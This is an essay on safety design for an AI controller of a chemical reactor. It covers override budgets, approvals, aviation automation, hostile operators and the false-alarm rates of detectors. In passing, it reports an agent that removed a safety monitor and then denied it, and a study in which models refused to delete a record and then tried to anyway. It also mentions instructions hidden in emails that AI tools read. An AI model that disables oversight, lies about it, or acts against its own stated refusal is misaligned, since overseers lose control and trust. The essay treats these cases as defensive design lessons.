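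According to the German site KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the Spec also says that a request made in one situation should not become a standing preference unless the user says so, and that a model's inferred preferences must never override explicit instructions at the same or a higher level. By that standard, thirty nights at 195 °C would not be permission for a thirty-first. In one of the Spec's examples, an agent pays bills automatically but asks first when the bank details have changed. A reactor controller could likewise raise the heat within its budget but ask first if the coolant flow has changed since the morning.

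In another example, reported by 日本時事新聞, a user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now wants a lava cake. The model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would like to wait, rather than placing the order without comment or flatly refusing. The reactor controller's third reply works in much the same way. But the user bears the consequences of eating the cake, while a reactor runaway could kill people who had no part in the decision, so the operator's considered choice is not enough once the budget has run out.

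In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets OpenAI's general position as warning people about a bad decision but letting them make it. A model may point out overlooked consequences, but it may not treat "its prediction of what the user might eventually decide" as a decision. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little help with hard cases. The bill and the cake each involve one visible change, unlike the reactor's seven requests, which all look alike.

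The Spec describes an aim that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). A week before publishing the new version of the Spec, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. A plant should therefore keep the log and the limits where the model cannot edit them.

### Who may approve more

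The operator can use the first 6 degrees without approval. Between 186 and 195 °C, approval should come from someone who understands the reaction and has no stake in tonight's batch, such as a duty engineer who covers several units. The shift supervisor is nearer and knows more about the day's problems but has the same deadline as the operator. At Texas City, a supervisor who was short of time initialled alarm checks that technicians had not finished.

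An engineer at home can't hear the pump or see the feed, but the controller can help by sending the readings. Engineers also feel the company's pressure for output, as the lengthening maintenance intervals at Alaska Airlines show, so the plant can have someone outside production regularly review a sample of approvals. Lowering the temperature or stopping the process should need no approval.

Going above 195 °C would change the operating limit itself, which calls for management of change, a formal review before anyone alters equipment, a limit or a procedure. The US process safety rule, 29 CFR 1910.119, requires this at plants that handle large amounts of highly hazardous chemicals, except when they replace a part with an equivalent one. Before the change, the employer has to consider five things:

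- its technical basis
- its effect on safety and health
- the revisions it requires to operating procedures
- how long it will last
- who must authorise it.

The employer also has to inform and train the affected workers before they start up the changed process. If the new limit were 198 °C, the reviewers would see that a normal swing reaches 204 °C, one degree below the trip. They would also have to specify how much coolant the new limit requires.

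BP's written policy at Texas City required a review whenever someone revised a startup procedure or intentionally ran a system outside its safe operating limits. But the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that operators and supervisors could write "N/A" beside any step and continue by another method. Its investigators concluded that this led the crew to treat the procedure as an outdated guide.

If an operator says that a cooling check doesn't apply today, an AI controller trying to help might mark it "N/A", which looks like minor paperwork, and continue. The software should accept "N/A" only for steps that engineers have listed as optional, and send any other "N/A" entries to the duty engineer.

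Management of change usually doesn't require a formal review of a setpoint that stays within its approved range, so engineers could approve 189 °C for months without one. Counting approvals would close this gap. For example, if engineers have allowed 189 °C on three nights in a month, the fourth request could require a review of the 180 °C reference value. The reviewers might find that 180 °C was too cautious and approve 185 °C, or discover that the crew has been compensating for a fouled heat exchanger.

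### Why overrides should end by themselves

People often need an override, which is a deliberate, recorded suspension of a limit or protective function. For instance, a technician may have to disable a trip to test its sensor. This becomes dangerous if the trip is still off after the test.

OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, warns in its process safety guidance that temporary changes have caused several catastrophes and tend to become permanent unless someone sets a time limit and monitors it. The 1974 explosion at Flixborough in England followed one such change. Workers had removed a cracked reactor and fitted a temporary pipe to keep production going, and no suitably qualified engineer checked the design. The pipe failed about two months later, and 28 people died.

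IEC 61511 is the international standard for safety instrumented systems, which are the sensors, logic and valves that carry out trips. It requires plants to define how long a protective function may stay bypassed while the process keeps running, and to provide other protection in the meantime. A written limit still depends on someone remembering it. If a plant starts two bypasses a week and people forget to end one in ten, about ten will still be active after a year. Software that ends each bypass at a set time prevents this, as long as renewals need fresh approval.

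Ending an override changes the plant's operation, so the software should warn the crew beforehand and lower the temperature gradually. A sudden drop from 189 to 180 °C in the middle of a critical stage could spoil the batch or surprise the crew. Restoring a disabled trip can also shut the plant down immediately if the temperature is already too high. The crew should check the reading first and, if it is high, cool the reactor rather than leave the trip off.

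The handover should also list each active override. One line, such as "189 °C until the batch ends, reference 180, late batch, approved by the duty engineer", gives the incoming operator both the total and the reason. The software can require the incoming operator to confirm each line and cancel any extra heat that nobody confirms.

### Should the operator have the last word?

An operator may know things the controller doesn't, such as that a technician replaced the thermometer that morning or that a pump has started to sound different. Engineers also don't foresee every situation when they set limits. Anyone who wants an AI controller to hold firm must account for cases where the controller was wrong and the operator was right.

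Aircraft designers have argued for decades about whether pilots should be able to override the limits of the flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and loads within which an aircraft can fly safely. Airbus has built hard protection into its airliners since the A320 of 1988. In normal operation, the computers prevent the pilot from banking beyond 67 degrees or exceeding a load of 2.5 g, two and a half times normal gravity, however far the pilot moves the stick. Boeing chose soft protection for the 777. Its control wheel resists when the pilot banks beyond 35 degrees, but the pilot can bank further by pushing harder.

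Supporters of soft protection often cite China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747 that went out of control over the Pacific in 1985 and fell about 30,000 feet (9 km). The crew pulled out at roughly 5 g, twice the design limit, and landed the damaged aircraft with everyone alive. A hard limit of 2.5 g might have prevented the recovery, but a hard limit on bank might have prevented the dive. The aircraft had neither, so nobody can say which would have mattered more.

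The 2009 landing on the Hudson River is evidence for both sides. The A320's captain could pull the stick all the way back without stalling, but in the final seconds the software held the nose lower than he commanded. Hard protection also depends on accurate sensor data. In 2008, faulty data about the wing's angle to the airflow made the computers of a Qantas A330 push the nose down twice. The captain's first pull on the stick had no effect, and more than 100 people were injured.

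The Boeing 737 MAX is the worst case. Boeing added software called MCAS to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s, not to provide envelope protection in the Airbus sense, and left it out of the pilots' manuals. MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, and when that sensor failed, it repeatedly pushed the nose down. On Lion Air Flight 610 in 2018, the captain countered it more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small to prevent the final dive. That crash and another in Ethiopia in 2019 killed 346 people.

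MCAS also had the weakness of a step check. Each activation could move the tail surface by at most 2.5 degrees, but the software could activate again after the pilot corrected it, with no limit on the number of activations. Boeing's redesigned version compares two sensors, activates once per event and can no longer overpower the pilot.

Both MCAS and the Qantas computers moved the aircraft against the pilot's wishes. A controller that declines to add heat leaves the reactor's state unchanged, so if it declines by mistake, the operator usually loses time but not control. This difference supports firm limits on adding heat and much more caution about anything the controller does by itself, including returning the setpoint to 180 °C when an override ends. The operator should be able to stop the setpoint from returning while someone checks the readings.

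A pilot heading for a mountain also has only seconds in which to exceed a limit, while an operator with a late batch can wait ten minutes for an engineer. If no engineer answers, the reactor stays at 186 °C and the batch is late.

When the operator says the thermometer is wrong, the controller can check it against a second one and send both readings to the engineer. It should neither dismiss the claim nor act on it without other evidence. The operator also needs a way to switch off a faulty AI. CISA and its partners advise plants to agree with their suppliers on when AI features can be turned off, and to let operators turn them off. Turning off the AI should hand the reactor to conventional control with the same budget, limit and trip, because otherwise switching it off would be the easiest way to get more heat.

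### Can a controller always allow a move to safety?

One proposal that would settle much of the dispute is to let the controller decline to reduce a margin but never let it block a move to a safe state. Cooling the reactor unnecessarily loses the plant a batch, whereas people may die if the controller wrongly prevents cooling. The rule would also have helped the 737 MAX pilots, who were making the safe move when they tried to raise the nose.

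It can be hard to know which direction is safe. Even in a reactor that can overheat, lowering the temperature can be dangerous. In some processes, the crew adds an ingredient gradually and relies on the reaction to use it up. Below a certain temperature, the ingredient reacts too slowly and accumulates, and if the cooling later fails, all of it can react at once. By HSE's rule, each 10 °C drop halves the reaction rate, so in a simple model the unreacted amount doubles.

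| Temperature | Unreacted ingredient | Heating if all of it reacts without cooling | Final temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 °C | 100 kg | 10 degrees | 190 °C |
| 170 °C | 200 kg | 20 degrees | 190 °C |
| 160 °C | 400 kg | 40 degrees | 200 °C |
| 150 °C | 800 kg | 80 degrees | 230 °C |

With these invented figures, a reactor at 150 °C looks safer than one at 180 °C but could end up far hotter. An operator who finds it at 150 °C might reasonably ask for more heat for safety, while a colleague asks for less. Heating it could set off the accumulated ingredient, and cooling it would let more build up. Stopping the feed prevents further accumulation either way, so the controller should do that first and then call an engineer about the temperature.

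Making one unit safer can endanger another. Restoring full coolant to the reactor takes water from the unit whose operators asked for it earlier in the day. If that unit also contains something that can overheat, engineers have to decide before an emergency which unit the controller should prioritize.

Chernobyl is the hardest case for the rule, because the emergency shutdown probably helped to destroy the reactor. Letting a controller block a shutdown would still be a poor remedy, because it might be relying on a faulty sensor and the crew would have no time to find out. The controller should instead act earlier, by counting the ability to shut down safely as part of the margin and declining requests that would take it away.

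The proposal therefore works if engineers define the safe actions in advance. For each product and each stage of a batch, they can list actions such as stopping the feed, opening the coolant fully and shutting down, in the right order. Any operator can order a listed action, and the controller carries it out at once, giving any warning at the same time. A separately wired emergency stop should work whether or not the controller would allow it. If it is unclear whether an unlisted action would increase or reduce safety, the controller refers it to the engineer.

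An operator may also combine the two directions by asking for full coolant and 3 more degrees. The controller should restore the coolant immediately and judge the temperature increase separately, against the same budget as before.

### What caution costs

The most obvious drawback of refusing requests is lost output. If the controller declined one useful 3-degree increase in every eight-hour shift, and each refusal lost 22 minutes, the plant would lose about 400 hours of reactor time a year. A manager would be right to object. But frequent refusals are also useful evidence that the reference value may be too low or the schedule too tight, and the plant can address either through management of change.

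Too many warnings cause alarm fatigue, and people stop responding. CISA and its partners list false alarms from AI as a separate risk because they distract operators and lead to further mistakes. The control tower in the 2025 Washington collision had this problem without any AI. Wilson (2026) told the NTSB in the presentation *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that alerts about conflicting aircraft were common there and that investigators worried about controllers becoming desensitised. The system also presented every conflict the same way, however severe.

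Wilson recommends clearer cues about severity, and the graded reply should follow the same principle. The controller can show a grant within the budget as one silent line on the screen and use a sound only for requests it holds. If a request for the first 3 degrees brought up the same red box as a request for 198 °C, the crew would learn to dismiss both.

Approvals can become a reflex in the same way. AI Guild Blue's *Your Agent's Approve Button Is Training Users to Stop Reading* (2026), an opinion piece from a design firm, argues that people who review an AI agent's actions tire within an hour. It offers no measurements of this, but it sensibly recommends letting agents take reversible actions without asking, using fixed rules for minor irreversible ones, and saving human attention for actions that are both serious and hard to undo.

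Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of its requests for permission. In an earlier analysis, the company found that new users let the agent run without asking in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in over 40%, although experienced users also interrupted it more often. They may have switched from approving each step to monitoring the work as a whole, which could make their supervision better or worse.

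A 93% approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the requests, because most of them may deserve approval. A plant could check by occasionally sending its engineers a test request that they ought to refuse, such as 192 °C with the coolant down by 15%, and setting the software to block it even if they approve it. An engineer who approves 93% of real requests but refuses nearly all the tests is reading them. If an engineer approves the tests too, they need fewer requests or more time for each.

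Operators can also work around a controller that frustrates them. They might enter a false reason, ask a more agreeable colleague to make the request, or switch to manual. At Texas City, board operators often ran the tower's outlet valve in manual during startups, although the procedure called for automatic control. They told the U.S. Chemical Safety Board that this gave them better control of swings in the liquid level. The automation handled a real problem badly, but switching to manual disabled the function that would normally have let liquid out of the tower as the level rose.

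Forbidding manual control would have left those operators with the swings. The plant should treat each switch to manual as a sign that something isn't working, record how long it lasts and ask the crew why they switched. If they say the controller keeps holding at 186 °C when the feed is cold, engineers can approve a correction for cold feed, and the crew will have one less reason to switch to manual.

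## When the requests may be hostile

These replies assume that the operator wants a good batch. Someone who wants the reactor to run away, whether an employee or an outsider using an employee's account, can ask for the same 3 degrees in the same words. The controller can't distinguish that person from a well-meaning operator by the requests alone, and its most important protections shouldn't depend on making that distinction.

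### Limits that ignore intent

With full coolant, the invented reactor runs away at 210 °C no matter who raised the temperature or why. A 6-degree budget caps the setpoint at 186 °C whether the requests come from a crew with a late batch or from a saboteur, and the trip acts at 205 °C in either case. If the budget applied only to people under suspicion, almost every honest crew could still drift to 201 °C. If trusted operators had a larger budget, so would anyone who took over their accounts.

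CISA and its partner agencies warn that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control. A model that adjusted the limit based on its guess about an operator's motives would be making such a decision.

Intent does affect how likely several defences are to fail together. Multiplying their failure rates gives the chance of all of them failing only if the failures are independent, and a hostile person may try to disable more than one. This is another reason to keep the trip out of reach of the controller and anyone logged in to it. Engineers have to build this separation in advance, and it also protects against honest mistakes, so there is no reason to wait until someone is suspected.

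### Why most flags are false

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 in 10,000 runs of small requests is hostile. A detector catches 90% of the hostile runs and wrongly flags 2% of the benign ones. Out of a million runs, 100 are hostile and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 19,998 of the 999,900 benign runs. Only 90 of the 20,088 flagged runs are hostile, or about 1 in 223.

In general, the share of flags that are real is

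hd ÷ (hd + (1 − h)f),

where h is the share of runs that are hostile, d the share of hostile runs that the detector catches, and f the share of benign runs that it flags. When h is tiny, the false flags dominate the result.

| Assumption | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|
| Original figures | 1 in 223 |
| The detector catches every hostile run | 1 in 201 |
| False flags fall from 2% to 0.2% | 1 in 23 |
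| Hostile runs become ten times as common | 1 in 23 |
| False flags fall to 0.009% | 1 in 2 |

A plant with three such runs a day would get about 22 false flags a year and one correct flag in about ten years.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made the same argument about computer networks. Axelsson's example was a small site with a million log entries a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten entries. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson also cited research on plant control suggesting that most operators would lose all faith in an alarm that was wrong half the time. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) concludes that the problem remains.

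*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for malicious computer commands that produced far more false flags than its developers expected. The paper still advises against tuning too many away, because the detector would then miss more attacks, and human analysts can sort through the flags. That is sensible when a false flag takes an analyst a few minutes to check, but in a control room it can put a named colleague under suspicion.

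The plant can avoid this by treating a flag as a reason to ask about the setpoint. If an engineer asks why the temperature keeps rising, the answer is useful in all 223 cases because the margin is shrinking in each one.

Nobody knows the true share of hostile runs, but attacks on computer systems are increasing. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The centre expects AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years (NCSC, 2026, *Cyber chief*).

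The FBI's 5 December notice, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), reports AI-enabled campaigns against several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October. The FBI calls AI "super intelligence" because of an executive order, as Skinner explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026). An earlier FBI alert, reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), lists energy and manufacturing among the targets.

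The FBI's warnings describe break-ins to computer networks that target accounts and data, rather than slow changes to a machine's settings. They are a good reason to secure the controller's accounts, but they don't make a flag much more reliable. Even if hostile runs became ten times as common, 22 of every 23 flags would still be false.

### What false accusations do to reporting

With 22 false flags a year and a crew of 20, each operator would come under suspicion about once a year. A plant learns about drift largely from operators who honestly log "late batch" as their reason. If that entry can lead to an interview with security staff, some will log a false reason, such as "cold feed", instead.

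The available evidence comes from health care. *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care*, a review of earlier studies, found that many nurses were afraid to file incident reports because they might be blamed, disciplined or fired. In the three English ambulance trusts described in *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From*, reporting had been poor, partly because of a culture of blame, but it improved as staff came to feel supported. These studies concern blame for mistakes, and an accusation of sabotage would presumably frighten people more.

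Suspicion may also make real attacks more likely. *Reducing insider risk through positive deterrence* warns that a strategy based only on command and control can set an organisation against its workforce. It cites research linking more harmful incidents by insiders to neglect of management that strengthens the bond with employees. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Mitigation* (2021) accordingly asks organisations to respond to unusual behaviour in a way that builds trust. At the reactor, the duty engineer should therefore phone first and ask about the batch.

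### What should change when there is evidence

That phone call also provides much better evidence than the detector does. Suppose four in five hostile runs come from stolen accounts, whose real owners will deny making the request, and one honest operator in 1,000 wrongly denies a request, perhaps after a misunderstanding. Operators would then deny 72 of the 90 hostile runs that the detector flagged, and about 20 of the 19,998 benign ones. Nearly four in five of the denied runs would be real attacks, compared with 1 in 223 of all flagged runs.

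The engineer has to use a separate channel, such as the control room's telephone, because whoever controls the session could answer a message sent through it. The check can't expose an employee who means harm and truthfully confirms the requests, so the budget and the trip have to stop that person.

Good reasons to start a security response include a denied request, use of an account while its owner is off shift, and an attempt to change the reference value or delete log entries. These events can have innocent explanations, but a person can check them, unlike a detector's classification of someone's tone as hostile.

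| | Benign drift | Evidence of adversarial drift |
|---|---|---|
| Budget, operating limit and trip | Apply in full | Apply in full |
| Request beyond the budget | The controller holds the setpoint and asks the duty engineer | The controller holds the setpoint, and nobody approves more through that session |
| Identity | The normal login is enough | The engineer confirms it through a separate channel |
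| People to alert | Duty engineer or supervisor | Security staff as well |
| Authority to change settings | The session keeps it, within the budget | The software withdraws it |
| Records | The software keeps the ordinary log | The software also saves a protected copy |
| Explanation | The controller gives the total, the limits and any alternatives | The controller says only that it is holding the setpoint and whom to call |

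Alerting both the supervisor and security staff helps because the supervisor can say whether the batch is really late, and security staff can see whether the same account has behaved oddly elsewhere. It also helps if the supervisor is the one making the requests.

The protected copy should include refused requests, sensor readings and approvals, and neither the session nor the controller should be able to alter it. It may be the evidence that clears an honest operator of suspicion.

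The FBI recommends revoking compromised credentials automatically and having staff review the case afterwards, because attacks that use AI move much faster than people. It also advises organisations to corroborate warning signs before acting on them, since an internet address from an old attack may now belong to an innocent user. Both recommendations can apply to the reactor. The software should act at once when an operator denies making a request, but a flag from the detector should only prompt a call.

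Revoking access by mistake in an office locks someone out for an hour, but a reactor still needs someone in charge after access is revoked. The software should therefore move the reactor to conventional control with the same limits, and leave the crew able to cool it or shut it down from the control room panel. If the software withdraws by mistake, this causes a delay but doesn't leave the reactor unattended.

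Hostile instructions can also reach an AI controller without passing through an operator's account. The FBI warns that attackers can hide instructions in emails or invoices that an AI tool reads, and says such a tool must not be able to change system settings without human validation. It also recommends short-lived credentials with narrow permissions. The reactor's controller could have credentials that let it change only one setpoint, to no more than 186 °C, and that expire when the batch ends.

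### Refusals that bind later steps

A refusal protects the plant only if the agent doesn't take the action later. In *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) gave seven language models tools for reading files, writing files and running code. One task was to delete a patient's record "just for fun". Four of the models refused in writing and then used the tools anyway. In one run, the agent called the deletion unethical and illegal, read the database several times, and then tried to run code to delete the record.

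This small study tested older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and gave each model one attempt at this task. It counted any tool use as a failure, even reading a file. But Yu and colleagues' explanation doesn't depend on the exact count. They say the agent went on planning after the refusal because the refusal was only text, and nothing in the software treated it as a final decision. They propose a separate layer that compares each action with earlier refusals and can stop the run. When they replayed the recorded failures, this layer flagged every unsafe action, but it reused code from their scoring program, so the result is weak evidence of how it would do on new cases.

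In the reactor, software outside the language model should store each refusal as a condition and check every later command against it, including commands the controller generates itself. The budget already does this for temperature. For coolant, if the controller refuses a second 5% cut, the software should store the 90% flow that cut would have reached, so that two 2.5% cuts can't reach it either.

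Binding refusals also remove the advantage of asking repeatedly. If an agent correctly refuses nine times out of ten, making its refusals binding cuts the chance of at least one yes in seven independent attempts from 52% to 10%, because only the first answer counts.

Honest operators need a way to get a refusal reconsidered, because conditions change and controllers make mistakes. An engineer should be able to lift the refusal. The controller should also lift it when measurements show a change that engineers have specified in advance, such as a repaired pump, but not because the request has been reworded.

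### How much should the controller reveal?

CISA and its partners want AI systems to be transparent enough for operators and engineers to take part in decisions. They also support secrecy, listing safety-related information and logic diagrams among the data that are "highly valuable to cyber adversaries".

Honest operators have a strong claim to know the limits and the reasons for them. Nobody had explained those reasons to the crew at Chernobyl. Hiding the reactor's budget would also achieve little, because anyone whose third request fails at 186 °C learns roughly where the budget ends, and the software can enforce it just as well against someone who knows the number.

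Security detectors are different because knowing what triggers one makes it easier to avoid. Operators don't need to know a detector's settings to run the reactor safely, so the plant can restrict those settings to a few people while showing the crew the reference value, the total change, the budget, the operating limit and the trip. It should still tell the crew that the detector exists and what happens after it flags something, because secret surveillance would damage their trust when they found out.

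It is harder to decide how much to disclose about the cumulative sum alarm, because the alarm helps honest crews notice a run of increases but can also reveal a hostile run. The plant could show the alarm to the crew without publishing the values that trigger it.

Once there is evidence that a session is hostile, the controller should stop explaining its limits in that session. An honest operator loses little if the control room's own display still shows the temperature and the remaining margin. But a vague answer at a critical moment is still a disadvantage, which is another reason not to trigger such answers with a detector that is nearly always wrong.

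### When benign drift comes first

A hostile act is easier in a plant that has already drifted. In the invented reactor, an honest crew running at 195 °C with 15% less coolant has cut the margin from 30 degrees to 6. An attacker would then need to remove only 6 degrees of margin instead of 30, so a step that was harmless in the morning could now be enough.

Drift also makes the attack harder to see. When ten overrides are already active, people may not ask about an eleventh, though a new override would attract attention at a plant that rarely uses them. Axelsson notes that an attacker can teach a self-learning detector to accept illegitimate activity as normal, and a month of benign drift can have the same effect. Drift can also cause more false flags. If the crew's habits raise the false-flag rate from 2% to 10%, only about 1 flag in 1,100 is a real attack.

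Security officials describe a similar problem in computer networks. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the head of the NCSC blamed the growing risk on "vulnerabilities that have been tolerated for far too long". The agency said attackers were not exploiting new weaknesses, and that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. These weaknesses are things like forgotten access keys rather than thin temperature margins, but people tolerated both because nothing bad had come of them.

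Restoring the reference value and closing old overrides therefore protect the plant against attackers as well as accidents. After a hostile act, investigators should also ask how much margin was left before it began. If they only establish that an attacker used up the last 6 degrees, they may miss that the plant's own crews had already used up the other 24.
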